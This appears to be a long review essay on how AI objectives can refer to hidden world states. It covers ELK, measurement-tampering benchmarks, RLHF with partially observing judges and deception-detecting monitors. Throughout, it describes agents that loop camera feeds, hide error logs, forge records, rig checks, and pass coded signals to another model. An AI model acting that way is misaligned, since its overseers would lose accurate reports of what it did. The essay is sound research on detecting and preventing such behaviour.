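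Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) explains why the ghosts are a problem. If the owner already knows what they would want in a world without ghosts, and trusts that answer, the AI only has to learn it. The hard case is a person whose reasons for being honest or caring for their family all involve the ghosts of their ancestors. On learning that there are no ghosts, they might keep these values without the old reasons, give them up, or keep only those they would have reached anyway. They wouldn't trust their first reaction and would want help thinking it through. The AI can't find the answer by translating the person's present values, because the person hasn't settled it yet.

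Demski's other example is depression. Many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another, although people talk about it as a single hidden condition. An AI that models each problem separately might be better at treating them, yet have no variable for depression. Demski argues that the AI should neither aim to convince people that depression has been cured nor go back to the cruder human model.

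Demski proposes that we judge the AI's estimates by whether we believe they track the truth. For example, we should be confident that its estimate of how depressed someone is correlates with how depressed they really are. Correlation with *our* estimate is the wrong target, because the AI could achieve it by fooling us. We can also believe that someone else's estimates are better than ours, such as those of a psychiatrist who won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression.

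This works if the owner knows that camera footage can be looped. They would then trust an AI that inspects the pedestal over one that looks at the images, and over their own view of the screen. An owner who believes every image would think both AIs track the diamond perfectly, and would have no reason to prefer the one that inspects the pedestal. The AI can know more than the owner about the diamond, but the owner has to know enough about cameras to recognise the better source.

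### Environmental goals

Four years before Wentworth's essay, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) described a more practical version of the task, which is to build systems that robustly pursue "environmental goals", the paper's term for state-based objectives. In its example, developers want a system to put food in a room, and they train it using a camera, a scale, and a person who presses a button when there is food. These signals suggest the goal but don't specify it, since putting in a non-food object that produces the same signals would fit the training data equally well.

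Taylor and colleagues point out that a design like Hibbard's still requires someone to specify how to represent a state, which utility functions the agent considers plausible, and how observations count as evidence about them.

Their own suggestion begins with one state *G* that certainly contains a sandwich, because the system watched someone put it there. The system then scores any other state *s* by its distance from *G*:

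*U*(*s*) = −‖*φ*(*s*) − *φ*(*G*)‖

Here *φ* reduces a very detailed state to a short list of features. Everything depends on which features it keeps, as three states show.

| State | What the system has done | Sensors now | Sensors after the system moves the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Put a sandwich in the room | Sandwich | Sandwich |
| B | Put a printed picture before the camera and a rock on the scale, and tricked the person | Sandwich | A sheet of paper |
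| C | Unplugged its sensors and connected them to a simulated room | Sandwich | Sandwich |

If the system chooses features that help it predict future observations, *φ* will probably separate A from B. But predicting observations doesn't require *φ* to separate A from C, because the simulation can match the real room whatever the system does next. For the same reason, a PSR for an agent that can only watch doesn't record whether a diamond behind a looped camera is present.

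Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest also using the past. Just before the system enters the simulation, it could still turn back and see that there is no sandwich, so the features of that earlier state should be far from those of A. If we also require features to change slowly, C must stay close to the earlier state, which keeps it far from A. For example, if the earlier state is 1 away from A and features can move by at most 0.2 per step, C is at least 0.8 away from A.

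But that protection weakens over time. After five simulated steps, the features could have moved all the way to A, and a *φ* chosen for prediction would tend to move them there. Taylor and colleagues present the idea as worth exploring and leave it to others to formalise and test.

### Three ways to teach the goal

Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) compares three ways to teach a system an environmental goal, using the example of building bridges.

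The simplest approach is to train a classifier on observations. Developers show it recordings in which someone builds a bridge and recordings in which nobody does, and the agent then acts to make the classifier label its observations as bridge-building. An agent that can plan could achieve this by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. The developers can add a negative example with a television in front of the camera, but they can't foresee every such trick, especially if the agent keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed.

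In the second approach, which Demski calls model-utility learning, the system first learns a model of the world by trying to predict well. The developers then train a classifier on the states of that model. If the classifier learns the right concept, the system will reject tricks that nobody anticipated, because in its model they don't produce a bridge. When the model changes, the developers can retrain the classifier on the original examples, much as Soares proposed for the diamond-making system.

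An accurate model of the world will include the labelling, because that happened in the world too. The classifier could therefore mistakenly learn that a bridge is whatever someone labelled as a bridge in this system's training data. Demski means the recorded labels, not what people would say if asked. The diamond example shows why more labels don't help.

| Scene | Recorded label | "The diamond is there" | "The image shows a diamond" | "Someone recorded this scene as 'present'" |
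|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present, camera working | Present | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gone, camera working | Gone | No | No | No |
| Gone, camera looped, known from inspection | Gone | No | Yes | No |
| Present, camera working, labeller made a mistake | Gone | Yes | Yes | No |

The third scene rules out the hypothesis about the image. The fourth counts against the intended hypothesis, even though that hypothesis is right about the diamond. No scene could contradict the hypothesis about the record, because the scene's label would have to differ from itself.

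A commenter on Demski's essay asks whether this is just overfitting, as when a system trained to play the piano in a green room learns that the room has to be green. The two problems have different remedies. Training in rooms of other colours would correct the mistake about green rooms, but more labelled examples would not rule out the hypothesis about the record, because every new example fits it as well as the old ones did.

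If the intended hypothesis is simpler, that could be enough for the system to prefer it when the labels contain no errors, since both hypotheses then fit equally well. But suppose ten of a thousand labels are wrong. Even if the intended hypothesis allows for random errors at exactly the right rate of 1%, it gives this set of labels a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁵, while the hypothesis about the record gives it a probability of 1. Under a rule like Hibbard's, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of length, the intended hypothesis would have to be about 81 bits shorter to outweigh the other. An agent that adopted the hypothesis about the record would have a reason to get more scenes recorded as "present", but no reason to guard the diamond.

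Demski's third approach is to have people evaluate the hypotheses themselves. One way is to ask them to classify made-up examples, including some from imaginary worlds where nobody labels anything. If people say an imagined pedestal holds a diamond although nobody in that world recorded it, they rule out the hypothesis about the record. This works because the classifier's only input is the state of the imagined world, which doesn't include the answer people gave from outside. However, the system has to describe its model's states in terms people can understand, which Demski regards as a large problem of its own.

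### Is experience all that matters?

If people cared only about their own experiences, the owner of a stolen diamond would lose nothing by watching looped footage of it. The best-known argument against this view is Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that can give us any experience we like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while convincing us that it is real. He expects most of us to refuse to spend our lives in the machine, which suggests that something besides experience matters to us. Nozick (1989) adds that few people would wish their children a happy life built on deceptions they never detect, such as friends who only pretend to admire their work.

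Even if only experience mattered, it would still be a hidden state to an AI. The AI can see a smile, but as Wentworth notes, a smiling face may really be a rictus grin. The dispute over the experience machine is therefore about whether the hidden states an AI should score include anything outside people's minds, not whether the AI should score its own observations.

In surveys, people's answers to Nozick's question depend heavily on how it is asked. The table combines figures from Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

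| Scenario | Who ran the survey | Share who did not choose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original machine | Weijers | 84% |
| You are already connected and may leave for an unpleasant real life | De Brigard | 13% |
| A stranger has already spent half their life connected | Weijers | 45% |
| A short version of Nozick's machine | Hindriks and Douven | 71% |
| A pill that gives the same pleasure | Hindriks and Douven | 47% |

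De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, attributes such reversals to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. On this account, Nozick's example is not evidence that people value contact with reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion as another possible cause. However, the 13% is only three of 24 people, and Weijers warns that differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The pill is also a different case because, according to the encyclopedia, it changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. Weijers designed the scenario with the stranger to remove as much bias as possible, and concludes that it neither refutes nor supports the view that only mental states matter to well-being.

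Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, replies that Nozick's argument depends only on the judgement that a life in the machine would not be the best life for someone, not on what people would choose. Most people share that judgement, even if bias affects their choices. Later versions avoid the choice by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in the machine. In one survey, more than 90% of people said a stranger should choose the real life, but they could not answer that the lives were equally good.

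These philosophers are testing theories of well-being, so they treat answers as irrelevant if they don't address whether the machine would be good for the participant. One participant refused the machine for a moral reason: "I can't because I have responsibilities to others". The designers of an AI system can't ignore such answers, because someone who refuses the machine for the sake of other people cares how those people actually are. The surveys therefore weaken Nozick's case against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it, more than they weaken the claim that people want an AI to attend to the world outside their own minds.

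### Utility without complete worlds

An objective can be about the world without assigning a value to every complete state of it. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski criticises what he calls reductive utility, the view that an agent's utility is a computable function of a complete physical description of the universe. On this view, if the universe consists of quarks and an agent values beauty, the agent's utility function must contain a procedure for detecting beauty in an arrangement of quarks. People had preferences long before anyone had heard of quarks, so this seems a poor account of what their preferences are about.

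Demski prefers a framework developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker in the 1960s, which assigns probabilities and utilities directly to events, such as "the diamond is on the pedestal". There may be no complete worlds at all, since one can always describe an event in more detail. The main requirement is consistency. If events *A* and *B* can't both happen, then

*U*(*A* or *B*) = [P(*A*) *U*(*A*) + P(*B*) *U*(*B*)] ÷ [P(*A*) + P(*B*)]

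After looping, the diamond is present with probability 0.5 and gone otherwise. If its presence is worth 1 and its absence 0, looping is worth 0.5, as before. The owner can calculate this without any opinion about the atoms in the pedestal.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) gives a further reason to prefer events. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory requires an agent to rank every way of assigning consequences to states, including ways the agent considers impossible. With the four states of the diamond example and two consequences, "the owner has the diamond" and "the owner doesn't", there are 2⁴ = 16 assignments. One of them assigns "the owner has the diamond" to exactly the states in which the diamond is gone. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework doesn't require the agent to rank such impossible assignments.

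Consistency alone doesn't determine how to extend a goal to new distinctions, however. Suppose the owner values "a diamond is on the pedestal" at 1, and then learns that there is a 20% chance that the stone is a replica. Any values *x* for the original and *y* for the replica are consistent with the owner's earlier valuation if 0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 1. An owner who doesn't mind replicas could choose 1 and 1, and one who considers replicas worthless could choose 1.25 and 0.

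A reviewer makes a broader version of this objection in a review posted below Demski's essay. They agree that the choice of ontology is a real problem, but argue that a solution must also specify the language in which the agent expresses events and how the values of those events change with new observations. They also say that infra-Bayesian physicalism, despite its difficulty with the monotonicity principle, shows that one can address the problem without giving up utility functions.

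The review also disputes Demski's case against computable utility. Demski's example is an agent that gets 10 points if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. No program can compute this utility from a complete record of the world, because no finite number of days without a push proves that the agent will never push the button. Demski replies that the agent needs only a probability that it will push the button, which it can update each day. But suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pushed on day *n* if the program halts after exactly *n* steps. An agent can simulate each day easily, yet no program can compute the probability that the button is ever pushed.

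None of this favours scoring observations. The events in Demski's preferred framework can concern things that nobody observes, and Demski considers it an advantage of reductive utility that it allows this too. The objection is also weak against the POMDP of the guarded diamond, whose four states leave out almost everything about the room. It applies to anyone who hopes to avoid the pointers problem by scoring the true and complete state of the universe, because someone would still have to identify the diamond within that state.

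### Testing a proposed match

*A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) suggests using a fixed list of examples to check claims that a variable in an AI's model corresponds to a human concept, the way programmers run a standard set of tests on new code. It was written with natural latents in mind. It criticizes Wentworth and Lorell because they keep returning to gases, dogs and biased coins and rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness, although debates about human values are often about concepts like these.

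The proposed list starts with balls in general, one particular ball, oranges, and a container of gas, then moves to dogs in general and one particular dog, and ends with monogamy and consciousness. It is so far only a plan for testing, and its author expects it to need many more entries.

Even in the diamond example, it matters whether the objective refers to a kind of thing or a particular thing. If a thief swaps the diamond for another of the same size and quality, "a diamond is on the pedestal" is still true, but "the owner's diamond is on the pedestal" is not. A variable that perfectly matches the first statement could still be the wrong one for an owner who values the stone because they inherited it.

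A sequel, *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), points out that even a particular ball is a hidden variable, since we receive only patterns of light and touch from it. The essay also stresses that hidden variables depend on the agent's environment. An agent forms the ones that help it compress its observations, and will need others if the environment changes. Language models have learned mostly from human text rather than from observing the physical world, so their variables may differ from ours even where both have worked well so far.

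Some concepts may not correspond to any hidden state that an observer could find without knowing what people want. One commenter on the test suite doubts that "chair" is a natural category, since office chairs and stools may have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Another proposes adding honesty to the suite and asks whether a person who sets a poisoned trap for ants is being dishonest. A third replies that "dishonest" already implies that the behaviour is bad, which is why people hesitate to apply it to an ambush in a war they consider just. To match that concept, a variable would have to track people's moral judgements as well as who deceived whom.

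## Can human judgments of what sensors show teach a system about what they miss?

Human judgments can teach a system about what its sensors miss if the system generalises in the right way from cases people can check to cases they can't. The judgments don't ensure this, because a system that learns to report the truth and one that learns to report what people would believe give the same answers wherever people are right. In experiments, language models often generalise towards the truth, though not completely. Training on the preferences of judges who see too little can make matters worse, because it rewards the system for creating a false appearance.

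### Two reporters

The guarded diamond is a simplified version of the SmartVault, a building that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI operates the vault's many devices to protect a diamond. The AI's predictor takes the camera's images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI searches for actions whose videos score well. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so the search may find one whose video looks good even though the diamond is gone.

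The predictor may contain information that would change people's judgments. For example, it may have to infer that the camera feed is looped to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They want to train a reporter, an extra component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on cases people understand, such as those in which a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

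Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in the room, the direct translator finds the point that holds the diamond and checks whether that point is on the pedestal. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person would conclude from them.

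The table shows their answers in the diamond example, assuming that the predictor has the correct model and that the person doesn't recognise the action that loops the camera.

| Action and image | Predictor's probability that the diamond is present | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard, diamond image | 1 | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Guard, empty image | 0 | "No" | "No" |
| Loop, diamond image | 0.5 | "Even chance" | "Yes" |

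If the training data contain only the first two rows, they favour neither reporter. If people mislabel some examples, the data favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. An AI that chose its actions using the human simulator's answers would loop the camera footage.

The direct translator supplies the connection missing in the pointers problem, between a person's concept and the system's model. But it can only translate what the model represents. Like a PSR, a predictor that has only had to predict images needn't represent whether a diamond behind a looped camera is present. If it doesn't, it has no latent knowledge of the diamond to elicit. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure only if the model understands the question and knows that its answer is wrong. In the diamond example, the problem therefore arises in full only if the predictor has also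 had to predict inspections.

### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues study the problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation, even an unlikely one, in which the method would produce a bad reporter. They want a method that keeps working however capable the AI becomes, because they fear that one that works for today's systems could fail suddenly, with little time to replace it.

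One proposal is to install extra cameras or microphones, keep their readings out of the predictor's training data, and show them to the people who label the cases. The labels then reflect some tampering that the ordinary camera would miss. But a reporter could still be a human simulator, by predicting the extra readings too and saying what a person who saw all the readings would conclude. In the diamond example, an inspection would be a good enough extra sensor unless the agent could swap the diamond for a replica that passes inspection.

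Christiano and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for labels from an insider. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and records what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. An observer might overlook the one the operator used, so a reporter that imitates the observer would lose points. A reporter that checks all hundred would avoid such mistakes but would still miss an attack based on a property of transistors that no person knows about.

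Another approach is to penalise features that the human simulator seems to need. The simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, while the direct translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to the person's, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. A very large predictor is a counterexample. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. The translation gets longer if the predictor represents the room as molecules instead of solid objects, and longer again if it uses atoms or fields, but the person's model stays the same size. At some point, simulating the person becomes simpler than translating.

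A penalty on computing time is more promising, because the direct translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to do its own reasoning from the video. But a large enough predictor could again make translation slow. With 10¹³ variables, even looking up the relevant ones could take longer than drawing the conclusions a person would draw. Christiano and colleagues leave open the possibility that a training set could include reasoning problems so hard that reusing the predictor's work is the fastest way to solve them.

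They also consider penalising a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation. If the predictor works out events in order, an honest reporter could answer first, because the theft comes before the final video. But a robber might tamper with the camera before deciding whether to steal anything, which settles what a person will believe while the diamond's fate is still open. The same is true of looping in the diamond example, where every later image is certain as soon as the agent acts.

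A third idea is to reward varied answers, because the human simulator gives the same answer about any two situations that look alike on video, while the direct translator distinguishes a safe diamond from a stolen one. However, Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. If the person gave a 5% chance to a looped feed and a missing diamond, this reporter would say "gone" about 5% of the time, regardless of whether the diamond was gone.

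The better versions of this idea reward answers that help a second AI, for example in guessing the predictor's internal state, which makes random answers less useful. But the reporter could pass information to the second AI in code, through its choice of words or arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Developers could make such a code harder to construct by limiting the wording and requiring consistent answers. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to these improved proposals because it thinks breaking them takes an additional pessimistic assumption about the world.

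The contest, held in early 2022, drew 197 proposals. The organisation awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, and found that most entries explored approaches it had already considered. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* later framed the problem as telling apart two causes of a good-looking prediction: an outcome that is actually good, or corrupted measurements. A detector could then raise an alarm when such a prediction arises in an unusual way, without having to translate the predictor's concepts. The worst-case problem remains open. Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly tested how well particular methods extract particular facts from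 existing language models.

### Benchmarks for tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues ran the first large test of tampering detection in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four sets of text examples, each with several yes-or-no measurements of some outcome. The measurements are always right in the trusted examples, but in the untrusted ones they are sometimes all "yes" when the true answer is "no". Roger and colleagues call these cases fake positives. A detector may use the text and the measurements but not the true answers for the untrusted examples.

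One dataset consists of short Python programs that simulate a diamond in a vault. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A protector takes one to four actions and a robber three to five, and the program then prints the greatest shine and hardness found in the vault and a description of the contents. In one fake positive, the protector has rewritten the checks for shine and description so that they always report a diamond. The robber then takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock. Each version of the dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples, and a tenth of the untrusted ones are fake positives.

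Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, including the tampered ones. They then tried to turn these models into tampering detectors and scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

The most widely successful method used examples of failed tampering. If some measurements are positive and others negative, something has probably interfered with them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier run on a model's internal activity, to tell such cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where every measurement is positive. Another method was to remove the direction in the internal activity that best indicates whether all measurements are positive, and train a probe on what was left.

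| Dataset | Measurements | A fake positive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness, description | The robber leaves a rock and the checks are rigged | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Bank website, call to the bank, transaction records | The AI forges the website and records | The probe for failed tampering does best, far from perfect |
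| Rewritten texts | Three properties of the new text | Other instructions add similar properties | The probe for failed tampering beats the simple methods |
| Computer programs | Test cases | A wrong program passes every test | No method clearly beats the simple ones |

On the stories, some probes trained only on trusted examples did worse than guessing, tending to rank fake positives above real ones. This is direct evidence that probes trained on trusted labels don't always learn the intended distinction. On the programs, the models struggled even to predict whether a program would pass its tests, so they may have had little knowledge to extract.

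According to the paper's main text, no method on the diamond dataset came close to a classifier trained on the true answers, but the summary table lists four that did. The tampering was written by hand or by prompting GPT-4, so no AI had learned it from being rewarded for good measurements. The text and program datasets contain no strong evidence of failed tampering attempts, which Roger and colleagues consider a serious lack of realism.

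### Models that answer wrongly on purpose

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a probe follows the truth or the model's answers when the two differ. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They trained eight base models on each of twelve datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

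They then trained probes on Alice's prompts only. A probe could fit that data equally well by tracking the correct answer or by tracking what the model was about to say, so they used Bob's prompts to test which it had learned. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between an untruthful and a truthful probe. In a harder test, they trained it on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest. Its ranking score was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's errors and 0.87 for one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts, which means it recovered about 75% of the gap.

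The results behind this average varied widely. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in and 40% on school science questions. Probes on the middle layers mostly predicted the true answer, while those on later layers sometimes predicted the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that was nearly as informative as the best one. Probes trained without labels, by requiring opposite answers to a statement and its negation, rarely copied the model's output but were less accurate.

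Mallen and colleagues also built an alarm that needs no examples of wrong answers. It records the pattern of probe readings across all layers on Alice's easy questions and measures how much a new case differs from that pattern. The alarm separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of up to 0.95.

These results suggest that something like the direct translator is often easy to find in existing language models. They are weaker evidence about the SmartVault, because the models had learned the facts before they were trained to give Bob's answers, usually with a small adjustment to their weights. On the models where Mallen and colleagues compared this adjustment with retraining all the weights, full retraining reduced the best method's recovery from 76% to 69%. The questions were also about sums, cities and reviews, for which people already have concepts, whereas the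 counterexamples of Christiano and colleagues concern predictors that use concepts unfamiliar to people.

Later experiments used models trained to keep a secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a word without saying it, although the word never appeared in its training data or prompt. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. A few months later, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. For instance, one model gave answers suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The best method in every setting was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue.

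That method works only for knowledge a model can put into words. *MechELK* (2026) instead locates internal features that appear to carry a piece of knowledge, uses interventions to test whether they do, and then amplifies them. It found latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report what the model knows, on the theory that a model can read its own internal states better than an outside decoder can.

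In all these experiments, researchers can check the extracted answer against one they already have. The diamond's owner can't do this if the camera is looped and nobody can inspect the pedestal. The only reason to trust a method is then its record on known secrets, which may not carry over to unknown ones, the same generalisation problem that the reporter faced.

### Preferences from judges who see too little

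Most developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rather than training a separate reporter. They show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, train a reward model to predict the choices, and train the system to earn high scores from that model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF rewards when the judges see only part of what happened.

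In their model, a judge forms a belief about the hidden states from the observations, and estimates the total reward of each course of events by averaging over that belief. The judge then prefers the first of two options with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*βd*))

Here *d* is the first option's estimated reward minus the second's, and *β* measures how consistently the judge picks the better-looking option. Standard RLHF assumes the judge sees everything, so with enough comparisons it learns the judge's estimates and trains the system to maximise them instead of the true reward.

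Suppose the judge of the diamond agent believes every image. The judge's score is then the number of diamond images, which is higher for looping the camera than for guarding, so RLHF produces an agent that loops the camera. On average, the judge overestimates looping by 0.5 and does not overestimate guarding.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the system looks better than the best policy would and the judge overestimates it more. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the system accepts a lower true reward so that the judge underestimates it less. They compare it to a student who spends a whole meeting proving to an adviser how much work the past week involved, leaving no time to plan the next week.

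Overjustification can happen to the diamond agent if its judge is sceptical. Suppose the agent can call a witness to certify that the camera feed is live, but loses 0.2 points per step by doing so. Guarding with a witness is worth 0.7, and the judge values it correctly. Without a witness, the judge gives probability *q* to the diamond being present after a diamond image, so guarding looks worth 0.9*q* and looping looks worth *q*. If *q* is above 0.7, the agent learns to loop the camera. If *q* is below 0.7, it learns to guard with a witness. The owner would want it to guard without one, but it never learns to do that.

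Lang and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.5 that at least one of these faults must occur if the policy that RLHF selects isn't truly optimal and the truly optimal policy isn't among those that look best. The theorem assumes that the state determines the observation, as it does in the diamond example. The proof follows from the definitions. The selected policy looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so the judge's net error, overestimation minus underestimation, must be larger for it. That requires more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation because the policy also looks better, or less underestimation, which is overjustification because the policy is also worse.

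An exception is a judge who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves. This judge would know that the agent loops the camera, and so would value the camera's images at 0.5. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

The model matches some behaviour that others have observed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* cites experiments in which language models trained on feedback misled people who had little time or expertise to check the models' answers and programs. In another experiment, an AI altered a file so that an evaluator would believe the AI had completed a checklist.

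### Modelling what the judges believe

If developers knew what a judge believed had happened after each observation, they could treat the judge's approval as a response to those believed events instead of the actual ones. Lang and colleagues tested this on two small software-installation tasks with simulated judges, who see only a log. In the first task, the agent can send error messages to a place where the judge won't see them. In the second, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can produce a long report that the judge would rather not read. Both tasks involve two packages, and the agent can also skip the second. Installing it succeeds half the time, except in the second row of the table, where it succeeds one time in ten.

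| What the judge infers from a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF that models the belief | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task: 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Install with normal logging |
| First task: 90% chance of a hidden failure | Install with normal logging | Skip the second package | Skip the second package |
| Second task: 90% chance of success | Skip the second package | Install with normal logging | Install with normal logging |
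| Second task: 10% chance of success | Install with a long report | Install with normal logging | Install with normal logging |

Modelling the judge's belief produced the best behaviour in three of four cases, while standard RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck because, under their theory, the feedback in the first task doesn't determine the judge's goal. A successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the judge's choices reveal only an average of the values of these two outcomes.

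Theorem 5.2 shows that, even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the judge's beliefs, two goals can't be told apart if their difference, apart from a constant, averages to zero under every belief the judge might form. In the diamond example, a judge who never suspects a looped camera gives no weight to "gone, looped", so the owner's goal, (1, 0, 1, 0), and the goal of seeing the diamond, (1, 0, 1, 1), produce identical choices. If the judge also sees inspection results, the choices do separate these two goals. Lang and colleagues also prove that, when no such ambiguity exists, small errors in the model of the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred goal.

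People don't form beliefs about every detail of a complicated situation, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* describes a judge's belief as a short list of features and how strongly each seems present. The judge's approval is a weighted sum of these strengths. The feedback determines the weights if the judge's beliefs vary in enough independent ways to cover every combination of features that can occur.

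Suppose the list of features contains only "the diamond is present". A judge who trusts the camera gives this feature strength 1 after seeing a diamond image and 0 after an empty one, so the difference in approval reveals its weight. If the diamond is then stolen while the camera plays looped footage, the outcome scores 0, as the owner wants. But if the list also includes "the image shows a diamond", the judge always believes both or neither, and the feedback reveals only the sum of their weights. The shorter list works only because someone has already excluded the image as a goal.

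Even then, the system can apply the weight only by determining whether the diamond is really present, which again requires the direct translator. According to the paper, developers don't need to know the judge's exact features. They can use a larger set if a linear map can convert it into the judge's features in a way that fits the judge's beliefs. The paper suggests adapting large pretrained models to supply such a set, but doesn't test this.

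The learner can also be the one that lacks information. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a system that learns from preferences while inferring the state from noisy observations. Some preferences depend on the history, such as a preference for images of the diamond that come after the system has guarded it. A reward model can fit these if it takes the system's belief about the state as input, but not if it uses only the current observation. The paper bounds the error that remains when the belief is approximate.

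In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that hand-written models of judges' beliefs don't carry over to open-ended work by language models. They train a second model, the monitor, alongside the agent to read the full record of what the agent did and expose deception. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's accusations, and for each one it confirms, the monitor is rewarded and the agent is penalized. Because the two models train together, the monitor can adapt as the agent finds new ways to deceive.

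Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier, the agent does not deceive and the monitor does not err at equilibrium, provided that an honest optimal policy exists and the expected penalty for a deceptive policy exceeds the advantage it gains from the judge's errors. For looping the camera, that advantage is 0.5 per step. A penalty above 0.1 would be enough to make guarding score higher, because the judged score for looping is only 0.1 above the one for guarding. With an imperfect verifier, a similar result holds if its errors are small enough that honest accusations still score best.

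In tests on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in a role-playing task by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative. It beat the best alternatives at completing tasks without deception by 15.3% in a search task and 39.8% in a simulated online shop. The gains persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent.

This is better evidence than a proof of concept with simulated judges, but the monitor can see the whole record, which the diamond's owner may not be able to do. The verifier can confirm only what that record supports. The monitor can catch an agent that looped the camera if the record shows it. But if the agent used an effect that neither the monitor nor the verifier understands, the record will include the action without explaining what it did, and the agent can still gain by deceiving them.

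## How would an objective over hidden states be attached to a neural network?

Developers can attach an objective to hidden states by adding a component that turns a neural network's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes an input) into a score. Some existing systems predict reward from an internal state, some measure how far an internal state is from a goal, and some use a probe to read a property such as truthfulness from a language model's activations. The score can depend only on what the network represents, so it matters what kind of state the network forms when it learns to predict observations.

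### The state that prediction produces

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers only to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by hidden Markov models. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and a hidden Markov model is essentially a POMDP without actions or rewards. The researchers knew the hidden states of each process and used Bayes' rule to compute the correct belief state for every sequence. They then looked for a linear map from the network's activations to that belief state.

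One process had three hidden states, so each belief is three probabilities that add up to 1, and we can plot it as a point in a triangle. The possible beliefs form a fractal. The researchers fitted a map from the network's 64-dimensional activations to these beliefs and found that a two-dimensional slice of the activations closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences and refitted the map, it sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting alone did not produce the fractal.

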